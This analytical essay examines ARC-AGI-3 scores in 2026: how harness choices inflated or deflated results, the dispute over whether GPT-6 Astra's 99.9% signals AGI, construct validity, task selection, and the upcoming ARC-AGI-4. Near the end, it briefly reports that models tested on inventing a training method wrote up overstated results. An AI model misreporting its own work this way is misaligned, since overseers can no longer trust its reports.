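2. The harness runs the function on all recorded moves and reports any wrong predictions.
3. The model corrects the function.
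4. The model searches for a winning sequence of moves in its own program, then plays that sequence in the real game.

Searching in a program uses no game actions, so this method suits RHAE well. But the program may be wrong about situations that haven't come up yet. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that a model of an unknown game generally can't be checked completely. In the invented game, a program could predict both moves correctly and still be wrong about the goal.

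The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public games with different harnesses.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema's score is somewhat inflated because when a game scored below 80%, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. PRO-LONG's best score, 97.4% with Claude Fable 5, similarly takes the better of two runs.

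By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed three more systems with self-reported scores of 99% or 100% on the public games. However, ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a general agent harness, scored only 5.2% even with memory and code execution.

### The dispute over a common harness

ARC Prize chose a minimal harness because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who build software around it. A developer who knows the games can put much of the solution into the harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that completes all the public games by replaying human games. ARC Prize compares a model without a special harness to a person who arrives at the testing centre knowing nothing about the games. Giving every model the same prompt and interface also makes their scores comparable.

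According to the technical report, researchers built harnesses around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. On a version of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that success with engineered harnesses doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the harness did carry over to tr87, which, like bp35, was not among the three games the researchers had worked with.

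OpenAI argues that a minimal harness isn't neutral. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests the models under conditions that are rare in their training and use. The two settings also give the models no information about ARC-AGI-3. Human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, which also supports OpenAI's argument.

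Chollet largely accepted the point. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. Different companies would then use different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue" but considered acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

Since September, ARC Prize has therefore published scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives all models the same interface and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features, which for OpenAI keep the hidden reasoning and compact long histories. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

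### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model ARC Prize reported on in this way. The table shows its scores and total costs on the semi-private games, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
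| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported only the 99.9% score. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many reports compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

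Constantin also points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning setting than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With the adapter, the reasoning setting barely affected the model's score, whereas with the Standard harness the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences between the adapter scores may be due to chance.

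The adapter runs were cheaper, but still cost much more than human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each success. All the runs in the table exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

### Astra's notes and action counts

Earlier models had trouble turning observations into a usable theory of a game. Astra wrote down its theories in its own compact notation. In one game with extendable coloured bars, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In other notes, Astra listed the coordinates of each control so it could convert a plan directly into clicks. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise.

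ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could write programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won.

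The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so Astra did better than the typical successful player. But the comparison may overstate how much more people needed to learn. ARC Prize paid them for completing games, with no bonus for using few actions, and pressing a key to see what happens is often easier than thinking it through. According to OpenAI, the models weren't told how they would be scored either, but they can reason at length before each action.

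### Scores at the end of the year

By December several models were close to 100% with their developers' settings. These results are for the semi-private games and come from Faisal, except Claude's adapter figure, which comes from ARC Prize's results table. That table doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to be Claude's Standard result.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
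|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter scores differ by less than 3 points, so they no longer distinguish much between the best models. The Standard scores differ by up to 31 points and put Claude ahead of GPT. These larger differences may mainly reflect how well each model writes notes for itself, since all three can learn the games when they keep more of their history.

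Contest entrants could build any harness but had to run it offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Frieder's agents scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. The agents kept notes of confirmed rules and rejected ideas, and saved reusable scripts.

A halfway report from ARC Prize describes Tufa Labs' entry, which led the contest in June. A small open model played by writing and running Python, and the harness dropped the oldest messages, much as ARC Prize's own harness had. The team found that hand-made tools worsened results and that most of the gains came from better models.

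The contest is also relevant to ARC Prize's doubts about engineered harnesses. The entrants had never seen the hidden games, so their harnesses did carry over to unfamiliar games of this kind. But the entrants had built the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, and the contest didn't test whether they would help with anything else.

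## Do near-perfect scores show general intelligence? The dispute in late 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. At a briefing that day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later see the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize, which had run the test, wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus called the result impressive but not proof of AGI.

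### What each side claimed

Most of Brockman's remarks were more cautious than the slogan. He said it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

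His case rested more on Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, than on puzzles. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. ARC-AGI-3 bears on part of that question, since it tests learning in unfamiliar games.

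The best argument for his view is Astra's breadth. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, Astra learned 55 hidden games, and the same model fills in forms, writes software and has helped to prove new theorems about prime numbers.

Brockman also argued that it doesn't matter whether a system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes, and that notes had worked surprisingly well. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him. Astra scored 62.7% with only its written notes, far above any earlier model under the same conditions but far below its score when it also kept its hidden reasoning.

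ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove a system had reached AGI. The benchmark's games have definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas real problems are more complex and open-ended.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the compact symbolic notes that Astra wrote about the games, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. He thought the key question was whether the ability still works when conditions change. He expected the best results where answers can be checked, and many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

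Experience with Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gives some support to this forecast. The model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants, and that most of the feedback was negative. These are users' impressions and not measurements, but a game with a fixed goal doesn't test whether a model can understand an unclear request.

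Commercial interests complicate the argument over the term AGI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Earlier in the year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term".

### Can one kind of puzzle stand for all abilities?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. This is hard to establish for intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. Vocabulary tests are a fairly good guide to general intelligence in people, because people who learn easily tend to pick up more words. A dictionary would get full marks on the same test without being intelligent, because it didn't acquire its words by learning them.

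A test can lack construct validity because it covers too little of the ability it is meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, but only in small games on a grid. The games involve no language, no other people and no conflicting aims.

Scores may also depend on factors other than the ability being tested. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, varied enormously with the harness. OpenAI argues that the better harness removed an obstacle. If so, the lower scores were partly due to that obstacle and understated Astra's ability.

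A model with a perfect score can also have large weaknesses. OpenAI's announcement reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because descriptions of old flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI also built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure contamination, but it shows that a model can still have much room to improve at a skill after saturating a benchmark for it. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games offer better protection against memorised answers, though not against practice on similar games.

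Developers have a reason to prepare their models for ARC-AGI. Four AI companies reported scores on it in their model documentation, and *ARC Prize 2025* takes this as a sign that the test had become an industry standard.

### How ARC scores relate to other scores

If the ARC tests measure a general ability, models that score higher on them should also tend to score higher on other demanding tests. ARC Prize's results table allows a rough check within the ARC series. It lists 19 models from July to November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The models rank in a similar order on both tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders.

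The scores themselves agree much less well:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet and Inkling score almost the same on the grid puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Some of that gap may come from different harnesses, which the table doesn't list. Still, a high score on the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. The similar model rankings on the two tests don't establish a shared reasoning ability either, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things.

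Comparing two OpenAI models shows how ARC-AGI-3 scores relate to scores on tests outside the ARC-AGI series. The ARC-AGI-3 figures below are for the Standard harness, and the other figures come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
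| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra's gains were large on some tests and tiny on others. The index in the last row, which combines several benchmarks, rose by only 0.3 points. Claude Opus 5 scored higher on the index, at 63.1, and scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3.

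In the table, a very large gain on ARC-AGI-3 came with almost no gain on a broad index, so we can't simply infer a model's other abilities from its ARC-AGI-3 score. But two or three models are too few to show that ARC-AGI-3 is unrelated to those abilities. These models are also all strong, and comparing only the strongest models can hide a real relationship, just as height may seem unimportant in basketball to someone who looks only at professional players.

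There is less evidence on real work. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench was the highest score in OpenAI's comparison, but still a long way from reliable office work. OpenAI's table has no human scores for that test, so it doesn't show whether Astra did better or worse than an employee would. A comparison with employees would be more relevant to OpenAI's older definition of AGI, which Forlini summarises as a system that does all economically valuable work at least as well as people.

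### New mathematics and 7.8%

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks that stay in one piece when any single link is cut. The conjecture is that every such network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. But the same model scored 7.8% on games that members of the public could learn in minutes.

Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found this the most interesting thing about the model. One possible explanation is that proving theorems and learning an unfamiliar game require different abilities. A mathematical problem comes with definitions and a stated goal, and a model has been trained on a great deal of mathematics. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

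Another explanation is that the harness kept discarding Sol's reasoning, which would hamper even a capable reasoner. Alberto quotes ARC Prize's finding that Sol usually understood a game's mechanics but failed to combine them into a plan. He concludes that reaching 50% would depend more on the surrounding software than on greater intelligence.

OpenAI's own experiment largely supports him. Better memory raised Sol's score on the public games to 38.3%, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on them. By that estimate, Sol was about 10 points behind the average tester, a much smaller gap than the official score suggested. The estimate also contradicts Alberto's statement that humans reliably score above 90%.

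Memory is only part of the explanation. Astra reached 99.9% on the hidden games with the same kind of features, so Sol still lacked something that Astra had. The 7.8% score reflected both a real weakness and a poor test setup, and nobody could have separated the two from the score alone.

### Selecting tasks that AI fails

The ARC tests are also hard to interpret because their designers look for tasks that people can do and current AI can't. Choosing tasks this way can make two equally able solvers look completely different.

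Suppose people and an AI system each solve 800 of 1,000 tasks, and whether one solves a task is unrelated to whether the other does. People then solve 160 tasks that the system fails (20% of 800), and the system solves 160 that people fail. People would score 100% and the system 0% on a test made from the first group, and the scores would be reversed on a test made from the second.

ARC-AGI-2 includes some tasks designed to target known weaknesses of reasoning models, and ARC Prize kept a game in ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two people had completed it. The low scores of early 2026 therefore showed that models trailed people, but not how far behind they were overall. This selection also affects later gains, because a developer who fixes a weakness that a test concentrates on, such as poor memory between moves, can gain many points without making the model much better at anything else.

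A reader commenting on Alberto's article defends this way of choosing tasks, arguing that the tests are meant to refute the claim that a model has human-level intelligence and can never prove it. The logic is sound. If AGI means being able to acquire any skill a human can, a single skill that people acquire and the system can't is enough to refute the claim, even if somebody went looking for that skill.

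However, a failure counts against a system only if the system itself caused it. Sol's low score looked like a refutation, but much of the shortfall disappeared when the harness kept the model's reasoning. The commenter goes too far in thinking that a score of 100% would mean nothing because developers reach it by training on many similar games. Astra's score refutes the prediction that such games would remain beyond AI, regardless of how its developers prepared it.

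### Searching through known operations

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, responds to o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by objecting to the puzzles themselves. They argue that ARC tasks can be solved by trying huge numbers of combinations of predefined operations, and that o3 did this with a great deal of computing power. Most problems in the physical world and in human affairs have no predefined operations to combine and no way to test a solution in advance. They conclude that success at ARC can't be a basis for AGI.

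In the falling puzzle, for instance, a solver can test the rule "move down two rows" against three demonstrations in a fraction of a second and discard it without harm if it fails. A doctor can't try every drug on a patient and keep the one that works.

The claim about search is only partly right. Search can solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, as the first contest showed. But AlexNot, a search program by Case and Danger, solved only 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, while the best language models score over 90% on the semi-private ones. Even a short list of operations has far too many combinations to try them all, so a good solver needs a way to choose the promising ones, and making that choice may be what takes intelligence. It is also unclear how much o3 searched, since OpenAI never explained how it worked.

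Search can also be useful outside ARC. Case and Danger applied their method to measurements of systems in physics, the life sciences and business, and it rediscovered known equations for how those systems change over time. The measurements were few and noisy, but the method could still check each candidate equation against them.

Pfister and Jud's point about testing is stronger. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses it, because players receive no demonstrations and lose points for unnecessary actions. Astra took few actions, so it didn't win by trying everything. But since the rules never change, a player who has learned them can test a plan mentally before acting. Marcus's doubts about open-ended tasks and ARC Prize's caveats concern problems where plans can't be tested this way.

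### Intelligence on human terms

Pfister and Jud also propose a different definition. They consider an agent more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. Their definition doesn't mention people, whereas Chollet's chosen range of tasks and the core knowledge that ARC assumes are deliberately human. This invented puzzle shows how much that choice matters:

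```
input      output

0 6 3      4 4 1
1 2 5      8 7 5
2 0 4      4 2 8
```

A puzzle's rule could be to read each row of coloured squares as a number, multiply it by 7 and keep the last three digits. This takes one line of code, but a person who sees only the squares would have almost no chance of finding the rule. ARC excludes such rules because they depend on learned arithmetic and on what the digits mean. A test made of them would be just as coherent, but people would score lower on it than a pocket calculator.

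An ARC score therefore doesn't measure intelligence across all possible kinds of problem. That matters less to the dispute over Astra, because OpenAI's older definition and ARC Prize's both compare machines with people, and testing whether a system can match people requires tasks that people can do. The human focus makes the tests narrower than the name "AGI" might suggest, but it doesn't favour either side.

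### Has the goal moved?

People who think AGI has been achieved can object that sceptics keep changing the test. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" (Fortune, 2024), then released a harder test. ARC Prize also described Astra as a step-function change, and another test is on the way. If no score could count as success, the series can't show when AGI has been achieved.

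ARC Prize replies that each version measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the tests have to change as AI improves. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as tests of passive fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems without interaction) and ARC-AGI-3 as a test of adapting to new interactive environments.

The record mostly supports ARC Prize. In its December 2024 post on o3, Chollet wrote that AGI would have arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He set this standard before ARC-AGI-2 existed, and the later tests apply it. ARC Prize also reported that Astra's results contradicted what it had expected about action efficiency. It would have had little reason to report this if it only wanted to keep the goal out of reach.

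The standard is hard to apply because a suitable task may exist even if designers can't think of one. The end point therefore depends on how inventive they are and how long they look. Alberto asks how many more versions can be made, and whether anyone can speak of AGI while another remains possible. ARC Prize could make the standard firmer by saying in advance how long designers would have to search without success before it accepted that the gap had closed.

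### Invention and ARC-AGI-4

ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

Mathematical results from 2026 make it harder to say where the gap lies. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade until Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about primes. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the same abilities in this work as in ARC-AGI-3: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. ARC Prize describes current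 AI as able to work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

That description may understate the results, because a precisely stated problem can still be hard. Mathematicians stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely long ago, but that was not enough for them to prove it. Still, in each of these successes, people had already posed the question, and the answer can be checked. The results are strong evidence of ability under those conditions and weaker evidence of an ability to choose worthwhile questions.

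Models look less capable when tested on AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

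Sol thus solved an old mathematical problem but largely failed to invent a training method. The ability to check answers can't fully explain the difference, because researchers can also check a training method by running it. But each check takes time and computing power, and a small improvement may be due to chance. The newer models' results also suggest that having the idea was only part of the difficulty, since the models still had to make it work. This was only one task, so it doesn't show how models would do on other inventions.

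ARC-AGI-4 will face the same measurement problems. An invention has no single correct answer, so exact match or a count of actions would not be enough to score it. An idea also stops being novel once it is public, because later models can learn it from their training data, as happened with Epoch AI's method. The tasks would therefore need to be replaced regularly or carefully hidden.

The choice of human baseline will also matter. Members of the public could solve the tasks in earlier versions without special training. Most people never make an original contribution to science, so if ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas at that level, it will compare AI with exceptional people rather than ordinary ones. That would make the complaint about moving the goal much harder to answer. ARC Prize could avoid this by using tasks that call for small inventions ordinary testers can manage, such as devising a new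 tool within a game.
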